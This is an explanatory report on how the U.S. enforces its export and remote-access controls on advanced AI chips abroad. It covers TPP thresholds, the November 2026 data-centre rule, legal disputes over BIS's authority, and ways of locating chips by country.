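# Which Foreign Jurisdictions Matter for U.S. Enforcement of AI Export and Compute Controls

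## What the controls cover and why they depend on other countries

The United States restricts who may buy the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted who may rent large amounts of computing power from such chips in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers both restrictions under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the U.S. rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have civil and military uses.

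China is the main target of the controls. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, and that AI models trained on these chips can help to design weapons. But a factory in Taiwan may make the chip, a company in a second country may buy it, a data centre in a third may house it, and the person using it may be in a fourth. American officials have no police powers in any of those places, so they need help from the governments that do, or a way to enforce the controls without it.

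### Licences and the Entity List

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item's classification, its destination, who will use it and for what, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The EAR apply to exports from the United States, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (a change of user or use inside one foreign country). Officials judge applications under a published policy. A "presumption of denial" means that the applicant should expect a refusal, a "presumption of approval" means that it should expect a licence, and "case-by-case" means that neither outcome is presumed. Licence exceptions let a seller ship without applying if the transaction meets set conditions. BIS pursues civil and administrative penalties for violations,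 and the Justice Department prosecutes deliberate ones.

Some restrictions apply to an organisation wherever it operates. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. BIS tried to close that route in September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed ones. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 after trade negotiations with China. With or without the rule, someone has to find out who owns the buyer, and the ownership records are usually in a foreign company registry.

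### What counts as an advanced AI chip

Advanced AI chips fall mainly under classification 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. The regulation sets performance thresholds instead of naming products. Its central measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the legal text in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines for a whole chip as:

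TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" is often the speed printed on a datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Many chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by bit length cancels out that difference.

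Take the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a technical page from a German university computing service, explains the asterisk: the figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips part of the arithmetic, and without it the speed is half. That gives:

1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second

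989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The 8-bit figures lead to the same answer. (Forgetting to halve is an easy mistake, and it doubles the TPP.)

A chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualifies if its performance is high enough relative to its area. A second class, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, including many consumer graphics chips, fall outside both classes.

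### Selling a chip and renting it out

When a company exports a chip, the chip crosses a border to a new holder, with a customs declaration and a consignee. Companies can also rent out a chip's computing power through remote access, in which the chip stays where it is and the customer sends data and instructions over a network and gets results back. BIS had long advised that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), since the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not lawfully import a thousand H100s therefore had a fair argument that it could rent them in another country.

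The November 2026 rule targets remote access to U.S. chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives certain companies more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, another country under a U.S. arms embargo, or Macau. A data centre using H100s would cross the threshold with its 758th chip. TechCrunch puts the number at about 750, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

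That is a small installation. Nvidia sells the H100 in servers of eight, so 95 servers are enough to cross the threshold, and at the chip's maximum of 700 watts the processors would draw roughly half a megawatt before cooling. A government that looks only for very large new buildings could miss it.

BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the same hardware. It also states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, so BIS is not the only agency with a say in how the United States treats a given country.

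### One chip through several countries

An H100 begins as a design at Nvidia in the United States, where BIS has full authority. BIS can inspect records and issue subpoenas, and the Justice Department can bring charges.

The chipmaker TSMC fabricates the chips in Taiwan, where trade and customs authorities can see the factory and its shipments directly. BIS reaches them indirectly, through a rule that covers some foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology, and through duties on the factory itself. Since January 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced logic chip leaving such a factory belongs in the strictest class, because the factory might otherwise take an order from a front company and never learn whose chip it was making. One way for the manufacturer to rebut this presumption is to provide a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS accepts.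 Another is to show, for chips packaged at an acceptable site, that the transistor count is below a limit that starts at 30 billion, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

An assembler then mounts the chip in a server, perhaps in Taiwan or elsewhere. If the chip crosses a border to get there, two customs services can inspect the shipment, but they depend heavily on paperwork, which can be false. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case the Justice Department announced in December 2025, prosecutors described a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Workers in U.S. warehouses allegedly put a fictitious brand on the goods and declared them as "adapters" or "contactor controllers", so foreign ports are not responsible for every failure.

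The invoice may go to a company registered in yet another country, which the servers never enter. Customs there has nothing to inspect, but the company registry, the tax office and bank supervisors can see the transaction, and their information can be very important. Morrison Foerster describes charges against two people behind a Californian firm, ALX Solutions, who allegedly routed chips for China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. About $1 million came from a company in China that was not the buyer named on the paperwork. The firm also failed an end-use check in Singapore, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be.

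The host country's authorities can observe servers most easily during installation. Customs records the import, a planning office approves the building, and a utility connects the power. Local inspectors can walk in and count the servers. American officials generally need the host government's consent to do the same, and a count made in March is weak evidence of where the servers are in September.

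The last stage is use, where the host country's customs service has no role. If a customer in a third country rents the servers through a reseller, the operator knows the reseller but may not know the customer. The host government could demand the operator's records if its own law allows, and the customer's home government could question the customer, though it may not want to. The use can also change without the chips crossing a border, so customs officials would not notice. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the new licence requirement when an operator starts renting them to a different customer.

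### Country Groups

The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, which BIS publishes in Supplement No. 1 to Part 740. Group A holds members of international export control arrangements and other partners; its columns A:5 and A:6 matter most for chips. Group B is a long list of countries that qualify for certain licence exceptions. Group D lists countries of concern, with separate columns for national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and a U.S. arms embargo (D:5). Group E covers terrorism and embargoes. A country can be in several groups. Israel, for example, is in A, B and D.

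China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is in D:5. Macau is in other D groups but not D:5, which is why the chip rules use the phrase "D:5 or Macau". Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman are in D:3 and D:4. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was also in those groups until 10 July 2026, when BIS moved it to A:5. The move would normally have ended the licence requirement for chips, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that BIS kept the requirement, with exemptions for the UAE government and for companies on an approved list.

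In October 2023, BIS used the existing columns D:1, D:4 and D:5 to set the boundary for chip licences, leaving out countries that are also in A:5 or A:6. None of these columns measures the risk that AI chips will leak to China. Saudi Arabia fell inside the boundary because of a missile designation. Malaysia has no D designation, so it stayed outside in practice until November 2026, except for sales to companies headquartered in China or another listed place.

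### The rules since 2022

In October 2022 BIS first imposed licence requirements on advanced AI chips for China. In October 2023 it revised the thresholds and extended the requirements to more countries, as just described. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it added the duties for chip factories and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but the older requirements for China and most of the Middle East stayed, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records. In January 2026 BIS opened some sales to China to case-by-case review. In November 2026 it formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, added the control on remote access and extended licence requirements to five more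 countries.

The January 2026 change fits awkwardly with the other controls. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), an exporter may apply to send chips from the United States to China or Macau without a presumption of denial if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, and the H100 also falls below both limits. The conditions are strict. The exporter must show that American customers will face no delay, and shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the application must list any in China and seven other places. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, justified the change by saying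 that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

The easier treatment applies only to direct exports from the United States. Reexports to China from a third country and exports to a Chinese company's operations outside China still face a presumption of denial. On paper, a Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Foreign officials whom Washington asks to police Chinese-owned data centres could reasonably ask for an explanation of this difference.

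Allowing more licensed trade does not make enforcement cheaper either. Morrison Foerster argues that it creates more licence conditions to monitor and will put more pressure on the government to stop unlicensed trade. Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal year 2026, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. That pays for more investigators, but BIS still has to choose which embassies to post its officers to.

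The United States has limited diplomatic leverage as well as limited staff. Senior officials can press only a limited number of governments at a time, and each demand about chips competes with demands about trade, military bases or oil. Washington can also use licences to offer a country easier access to chips in return for better policing, but it has less to offer once it has granted that access. For each country in the chain, it can work with the government, pressure it, or bypass it by placing duties on the companies that want American chips. It has to decide where to use its officers, bargaining effort and licences.

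## Establishing what U.S. law can reach in a foreign data centre

Suppose a company in Portugal bought 4,000 H100s in 2025, installed them near Lisbon and rented them to European customers. In 2027, without moving the chips, it starts renting 1,000 of them to the Portuguese subsidiary of a Chinese company. To show that the operator needs a licence, an American official has to establish that the chips are subject to the EAR, that somebody has exported, reexported or transferred them, and that the EAR control the destination, the user or the use. There is no violation unless all three conditions are met. Establishing them would still not give the official the right to enter the data centre.

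### Jurisdiction over the chip

The EAR apply to goods in the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. The H100s in Portugal don't fit either description very well, because TSMC fabricated them in Taiwan and their servers may come from there too. BIS reaches such chips through a foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that a rule of this kind covers a product made entirely abroad, with no American parts, if it is the direct product of American technology, software or equipment. The H100's design is American, and so is some of the equipment in any advanced chip factory.

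The version for advanced AI chips is section 734.9(h) of the EAR. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* revised that section in January 2025. When BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the section's worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS therefore has jurisdiction over a sale from Taiwan to Portugal even if no American company handles the goods.

Under the *de minimis* provisions, a foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up a small share of its value, usually 25 per cent or less. BIS has largely closed this route for AI chips. National Law Review reports that a foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR stays subject when it is built into a board or a server. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a note in the November 2026 rule that bars resellers from relying on the *de minimis* provisions if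 they have reason to know "at any point in the chain" that the product will go to a prohibited use.

This is the easiest part of the case to prove because most of the evidence is held in the United States. BIS can ask Nvidia, a U.S. company, whether it designed a particular chip.

### What counts as a transaction

The EAR control exports, reexports and transfers, so jurisdiction over a chip does not by itself restrict what its owner does with it. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in January 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, reexport or transfer, and reaffirmed that advice in 2014. The firm concludes that before November 2026, U.S. export controls did not stop a data centre from serving a customer even if shipping the chips to that customer would have required a licence.

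The November 2026 rule avoids this problem by focusing on what the chips are used for. BIS now treats a switch "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as an in-country transfer (quoted by WilmerHale). A licence may therefore be necessary even if the equipment stays in the same facility with the same operator (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). The duty falls on whoever possesses the chips, even if they had no part in importing them. In the Portuguese example, the operator makes the transfer by giving the Chinese subsidiary access.

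Chips in an American data centre have not left the country, so there is no export or foreign transfer to control. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule does not reach computing power rented from a facility in the United States. A Chinese company may therefore be able to rent computing power in Virginia that an operator near Lisbon could supply only under licence, though BIS could at least subpoena the Virginia operator. WilmerHale found no exception in the new control for foreign data centres run by U.S.-headquartered companies.

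### The control on data centres

Exports of advanced AI chips to some destinations, though not Portugal, need a licence whoever receives them. Exports to some users need one wherever the users are, because they are on the Entity List or have a Chinese parent. The new control, section 744.24, concerns use, and requires a licence when a supplier knows that chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power "to or for" companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a Group D:5 country. According to National Law Review, the group has 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also lists Cambodia, Iraq and Nicaragua.

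Section 744.24 covers items classified under 3A090 and 4A090 (except high-bandwidth memory) and the related software and technology. No licence exception is available. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary tries to buy the same chips.

#### The threshold in hardware

It takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold, but far fewer chips from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. National Law Review puts each B200 chip in a GB200 rack at about 36,000 TPP, so:

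36,000 × 72 = 2,592,000 TPP per rack

12,000,000 ÷ 2,592,000 = 4.6 racks

The fifth rack crosses the threshold. The more powerful GB300 rack has about 3,888,000 TPP, so four are enough to cross it. The Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. BIS's May 2025 guidance directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, nearly twenty times the power that 758 H100s draw before cooling.

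Still, a patient customer could do a lot below the threshold. TPP measures speed, and the threshold on its face sets no limit on how long a customer keeps its access. Suppose that a Chinese company rents 757 H100s for a year and trains a model at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is a plausible rate:

757 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations

European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Chinese company could train a model using close to that many operations without anyone needing a licence under section 744.24.

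#### Adding up customers and sites

The threshold applies to the access that the restricted companies receive, not to the size of the data centre. The 1,000 H100s that the Portuguese operator rents to the Chinese subsidiary total 15,832,000 TPP, which is over the threshold. If the operator rented the subsidiary 700 instead, the total would be 11,082,400 TPP and the operator would not need a licence on this ground.

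Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find that the rule does not clearly resolve whether operators must count separate restricted customers' rentals together. If they need not, an operator could serve a dozen unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each, and the threshold would limit each customer but not the total. BIS could settle this with one sentence, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

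Dividing chips among several buildings does not keep an operator under the threshold if the buildings are linked. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) quotes a definition under which data centres are linked if their network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital connection is enough, and the definition does not confine linked sites to one country, so an operator with 500 H100s on each side of a border could be over the threshold while the authorities in each country saw only 500.

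#### Customers and the people behind them

The subsidiary in Portugal counts, despite its own address, because its ultimate parent is in China. BIS expects operators to check for direct or indirect control as well as ownership, so that Chinese companies cannot escape "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs" (preamble, quoted in National Law Review). Holland & Knight considers this an expansive reading of "ultimate parent". Checking control is also harder, because a share register may show only who owns a company.

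The words "to or for" extend the control to intermediaries. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that access can be "for" a restricted company if a customer from elsewhere trains AI models for that company, helps train them or provides models to it. Providing models is a very broad category. If a German software firm rents 1,000 H100s in Portugal, trains a model and licenses it to a retailer in Shanghai, then on a literal reading the data centre's operator may now need a licence, even if the retailer is one of the German firm's several hundred customers and has never touched the servers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect operators to need new contract terms that oblige customers to disclose such arrangements.

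#### Presumed knowledge

A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, but under the EAR this includes awareness that the use is highly probable. BIS also expects the supplier to get enough information about the data centre's customer checks to show BIS, including whether any customer has owners or controllers in the restricted countries. If the data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before it ships.

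Suppliers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that renting too much computing power to restricted companies will itself require a licence, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. An operator that has received this warning will struggle to claim that it did not know the rule. BIS can also inform a company that it needs a licence for particular items and customers, which is useful when officials have intelligence about a data centre that its supplier could not have found.

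These duties let BIS obtain information from a foreign data centre through a company it can punish, without going through the foreign government. They work best when the data centre's operator wants more chips, because a supplier has little leverage over an operator that already has enough. The Portuguese operator, for example, may have bought its last H100 two years before it met its Chinese customer.

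#### Existing services

Data centres that were already selling large amounts of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that filing an application by then is not enough.

The text does not define "significant volume of compute power". WilmerHale infers that BIS probably means the 12,000,000 threshold, and notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. Operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to restrict future purchases because it has no direct way to take back what operators have already bought.

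#### Recommender systems

Computing power is exempt if it runs only commercial recommender systems, the programs that rank products in an online shop or choose the next video in a social media feed. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these systems are exempt because they "do not pose the same national security threat". The system must be designed exclusively for this purpose, and customers must use it for nothing else. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that generative models do not qualify. Anyone relying on the exemption must file a report with BIS.

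An inspector cannot verify a claim about how a data centre uses its servers by looking at the hardware, because the same servers can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another. Verification would require operating logs or other evidence of what the chips were doing, and BIS cannot directly obtain those records for most foreign data centres.

### The older control and the words "for an entity"

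BIS also relies on section 744.23(a)(3), a control that it adopted in October 2023 and put into force that November. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country "for an entity" that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. Many companies apparently read this as barring a Chinese company from receiving the chips but not from renting them.

BIS reads "for an entity" to cover shipments on a restricted company's behalf, as well as shipments with such a company as the recipient or end user. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, it wrote that the control "is not, and has never been limited only to" the latter. Its examples of shipments on a company's behalf are those where a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of the data centre, meaning that it used more than 50 per cent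 of the total compute.

The two controls cover different arrangements. The table shows what happens when a data centre rents some of its H100s to a single Chinese-owned customer that did not buy the chips.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the customer | Share of compute | Aggregate TPP rented | Over 50 per cent (section 744.23) | Over 12,000,000 TPP (section 744.24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
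| 300 | 200 | 67% | 3,166,400 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 12,665,600 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15,832,000 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 7,916,000 | No | No |

A small data centre built around one Chinese tenant comes under the older control, and a large data centre with a substantial Chinese minority comes under the new control. In the case shown in the final row, BIS would need some other ground to object.

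The 50 per cent test also leaves unclear whether the customer must be the main user of the whole data centre or only of the servers it rents. Steptoe asks whether "bare-metal" rental, in which a provider hands over whole servers to one customer, remains possible. A Chinese company might rent only a twentieth of a data centre but be the exclusive user of every server it rents.

BIS's reading matters most for past deals. If section 744.23 has always meant this, companies that supplied chips in 2024 to a data centre intended mainly for Chinese tenants may have broken the law without realising it. BIS advises companies in violation to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

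### The dispute over BIS's authority

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data centres "significant but contestable". National Law Review openly mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed unnoticed since 2023. Much in the record supports the critics. BIS had twice advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, and the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services. National Law Review adds that BIS said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions on AI models that would have limited such services to China. A May 2025 policy statement, described by Kirkland & Ellis (2025), referred to controls that "may apply" to chips used for training AI models, wording that fits poorly with a prohibition already in force.

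In further guidance issued on a weekend in 2026, BIS announced that it would enforce the licence requirement for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. BIS did not tell data centres to stop using the chips they already had.

A company accused over a deal from 2024 would raise all this in court. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court said that courts should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own regulation if the reading unfairly surprises the people it binds. Criminal charges would be even harder to prove, because prosecutors must show that the violation was wilful and the defendant could produce BIS's own advice.

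WilmerHale's doubts extend to the statute behind the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. It is not obvious that this includes a service that one foreign company provides to another. BIS seems to have had doubts too, because it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the statute to remote access through cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the November rule. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

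BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needs a licence to receive the chips, but it can get much the same benefit by renting them. That is a good reason for having the rule, though it does not show that Congress gave BIS the power to make it. The argument about transfers is legally stronger. The EAR have long restricted how people use goods after delivery, such as using an industrial machine to make missiles. If a change of use can be a transfer in that case, BIS can argue that it can also be one in a data centre.

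The doubts are stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. A server maker that ships new chips to Portugal is plainly exporting or reexporting them, and BIS can refuse a licence because of how the buyer will use them. I expect this part would survive a challenge. Whether the rule can cover the rental of chips already in Portugal is more doubtful, because the only new event is a contract between two companies there. The claim about deals made since 2023 is the weakest.

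A court may not rule on this for a long time. The 2018 Act exempts most of BIS's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency in court. Many companies would have to wait until BIS penalised them to raise the argument, and an operator that needs American chips has good reason to settle instead. Until a court rules, a foreign government that does not want to help has a respectable legal excuse for refusing.

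### Enforcement on foreign soil

International law lets a state legislate about some conduct abroad, but the state may not send officers to enforce its laws in another country without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice set out this principle in the *Lotus* case in 1927. Even if the U.S. rule is legally sound, American agents cannot search the data centre, seize a server or arrest the manager without Portugal's agreement.

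#### What the United States can do alone

Most of Washington's power to act on its own comes from the operator's need for more American goods. BIS can deny a licence for the next shipment or tell suppliers that they need one. It can add the operator to the Entity List, or temporarily prohibit exports to it while an investigation continues. The EAR also forbid people to service or finance an item when they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it, so the operator could lose repairs and software updates for its existing machines. NTD reports that BIS's 2026 guidance did not cut off servicing.

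Such measures can ruin a cloud company that plans to expand, but they do much less to a shell company set up to own one cluster of servers. The shell company may never buy another chip, and its owners can register a new company for the next cluster.

The Justice Department can seize assets in the United States and prosecute people and companies within its reach, including foreigners who travel there. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, it can also compel cloud providers subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even data stored abroad. A U.S.-owned data centre in Portugal is therefore much more exposed to U.S. enforcement than a Portuguese-owned one, whose manager may be able to avoid prosecution by staying out of the United States.

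Washington can also put pressure on the whole country. BIS warned in the November rule that it would watch for governments that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. These measures don't need the other government's consent, but they hurt many companies that have done nothing wrong and may antagonise the officials whose help American investigators need.

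#### What needs the host state

Entry is the simplest case, because Washington can obtain consent in advance in exchange for access to chips. A programme that BIS created in 2024 let foreign data centres apply for approved status, which made chips easier to obtain. They had to accept on-site inspections, according to the trade publication Capacity, and the host government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The November 2026 rule abolished this programme. BIS can still make inspections a condition of an individual licence, but an operator that has never needed a licence has not agreed to them.

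If the operator will not hand over its records, American prosecutors can ask for them under a mutual legal assistance treaty, where one exists. The host country's authorities then gather the evidence under their own law, which can take many months. In that time, cloud customers can move their work elsewhere and routine deletion can remove the logs.

Seizure and arrest usually require an offence under local law, which smuggling is more likely to involve than rental. A smuggler who lied on a customs form has probably broken the law of the country where he filed it. The Portuguese operator has imported its chips lawfully, declared its income and signed an honest contract with a real customer, so it may have broken only American law. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so even a host government friendly to Washington could be unable to hand anyone over.

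Prosecutors can sometimes get round this by charging a different offence. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. The case arose from American sanctions on Iran, and Canada had no equivalent sanctions at the time. A Canadian judge nevertheless let the extradition case proceed in 2020, because the essence of the charge was fraud against a bank. Within days of the arrest, China detained two Canadians. It held them until September 2021, when Meng reached an agreement with American prosecutors and went home without being extradited. Other governments will remember those detentions when Washington asks them to arrest a Chinese executive.

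The new duty on suppliers could create similar opportunities for enforcement. A data centre that wants chips must now tell its supplier who its customers are. If it lies to get the chips, it may have committed fraud under its own country's law, and local police may be able to act without taking a view on American export controls. An operator that refuses to answer has not lied, and one that bought its chips before the rule may never have had to answer.

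## Finding out where the chips and computing capacity are

BIS cannot question the Portuguese operator until it knows about the 4,000 H100s near Lisbon, and it may have no record of them. An ordinary buyer in Portugal did not need a licence in 2025. If the servers came straight from Taiwan, nobody filed an American export declaration, and Nvidia may know only which company it invoiced. Officials who want to compare whole countries have the same difficulty, because they have to work out where the world's AI chips are from records that companies and governments keep for other purposes.

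### Nvidia's sales in Singapore

Nvidia sells most of the chips that the controls cover, so its accounts are an obvious place to start. In the quarter that ended in October 2024, it attributed about $7.7 billion of its $35.1 billion revenue, or 22 per cent, to Singapore. The figure drew attention early in 2025, when American politicians asked whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained chips through Singapore. Singapore's share was 18 per cent ($23.7 billion of $130.5 billion) for the full fiscal year to January 2025 and 22 per cent in the quarter to July 2025.

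These figures show where Nvidia sent its bills. According to its annual report for fiscal 2025, customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing, and shipments to Singapore were less than 2 per cent of total revenue. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, told Parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to the country were less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Both figures measure deliveries as a share of revenue, so they don't establish the often-repeated claim that "1 per cent of the chips are used in Singapore".

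A rough conversion into chips shows how much the choice of figure matters. Assume that all the revenue came from chips like the H100 at $30,000 each:

$23,700,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 790,000 chips billed to Singapore

1% × $130,500,000,000 ÷ $30,000 = 43,500 chips delivered to Singapore, at most

Billing data would overstate Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales at least eighteenfold, whatever the price of a chip. But 43,500 H100s are 57 times the number needed to cross the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so even a tiny share of Nvidia's sales can leave Singapore with many chips to inspect.

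Delivery records can also misstate where chips end up. Nvidia delivers many of its chips to manufacturers in Taiwan and elsewhere, which build them into servers and ship the servers onward. Nvidia may therefore record chips that end up at a Singaporean bank as delivered to Taiwan. The records can also overstate how many chips are in Singapore, because a distributor there can accept a delivery and send it to Malaysia a week later.

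A customer's home country can differ from both the country where the sale is billed and the country where the chips are installed. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2025 that over 99 per cent of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. That is reassuring about who placed the orders, but it doesn't establish where the chips went, since an American cloud company can put its servers in Malaysia.

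A ranking of countries by computing capacity should be based on where chips are used, because inspectors can count servers there and the host government can demand an operator's records. If officials use billing location instead, they will send inspectors to a country with few servers. Billing and delivery locations are still worth recording separately. Heavy billing suggests that a country's banks and company registry hold useful evidence, and heavy deliveries with little installed capacity suggest that its customs service should check outgoing shipments.

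### Customs records, surveys and licences

Customs statistics show how goods move better than company accounts do, but international tariff codes do not isolate AI chips. Complete AI servers share a heading with ordinary computers, and accelerator boards may be listed among computer parts. Analysts therefore look for sudden jumps in trade value that ordinary computers could not explain. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips in the years after the controls on China tightened, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

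Those import figures do not show where the servers went afterwards. Some may have stayed in local data centres, some of which served Chinese customers, and others may have been reexported. Analysts can subtract recorded reexports from imports, or compare Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia with Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan. A gap between those two figures may be a sign of diversion, but goods in transit, free-trade zones and differences in how shipments are valued also produce gaps. If a smuggler declares servers as "adapters", they do not appear in the trade figures for servers.

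Researchers who survey data centres use company announcements, planning documents, satellite images and power contracts to estimate how much hardware each site could hold. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so a site with 10 megawatts for its computers could run nearly 8,000 of them. But power capacity shows only how many chips a site could run, not how many it has. Singapore's digital regulator put the country's data-centre capacity at more than 1.4 gigawatts in 2024. That is enough for over a million H100s, but most of it obviously serves ordinary websites, banks and business software.

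BIS's licence records are more specific, naming the parties, the goods and the destination. But they show what BIS allowed, which may differ from what a company delivered. They also leave out purchases that needed no licence. Until November 2026, those included most purchases in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so the records are least complete for some of the countries that now concern BIS most.

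### Estimates of capacity by country

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, gives the most thorough public estimate, based on public information about roughly 500 systems. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the data, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries together about 10 per cent. The data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

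That coverage leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose the survey captured 15 per cent of the world's capacity, and that countries other than the United States and China have 20 per cent of the capacity it missed. Their true share would then be:

(0.15 × 10%) + (0.85 × 20%) = 18.5%

This is nearly double the share in the data. The missing systems also probably differ from the documented ones. American companies announce large clusters to impress investors, while Chinese operators have had good reason to disclose less since 2022, and shell companies with smuggled servers won't disclose them at all.

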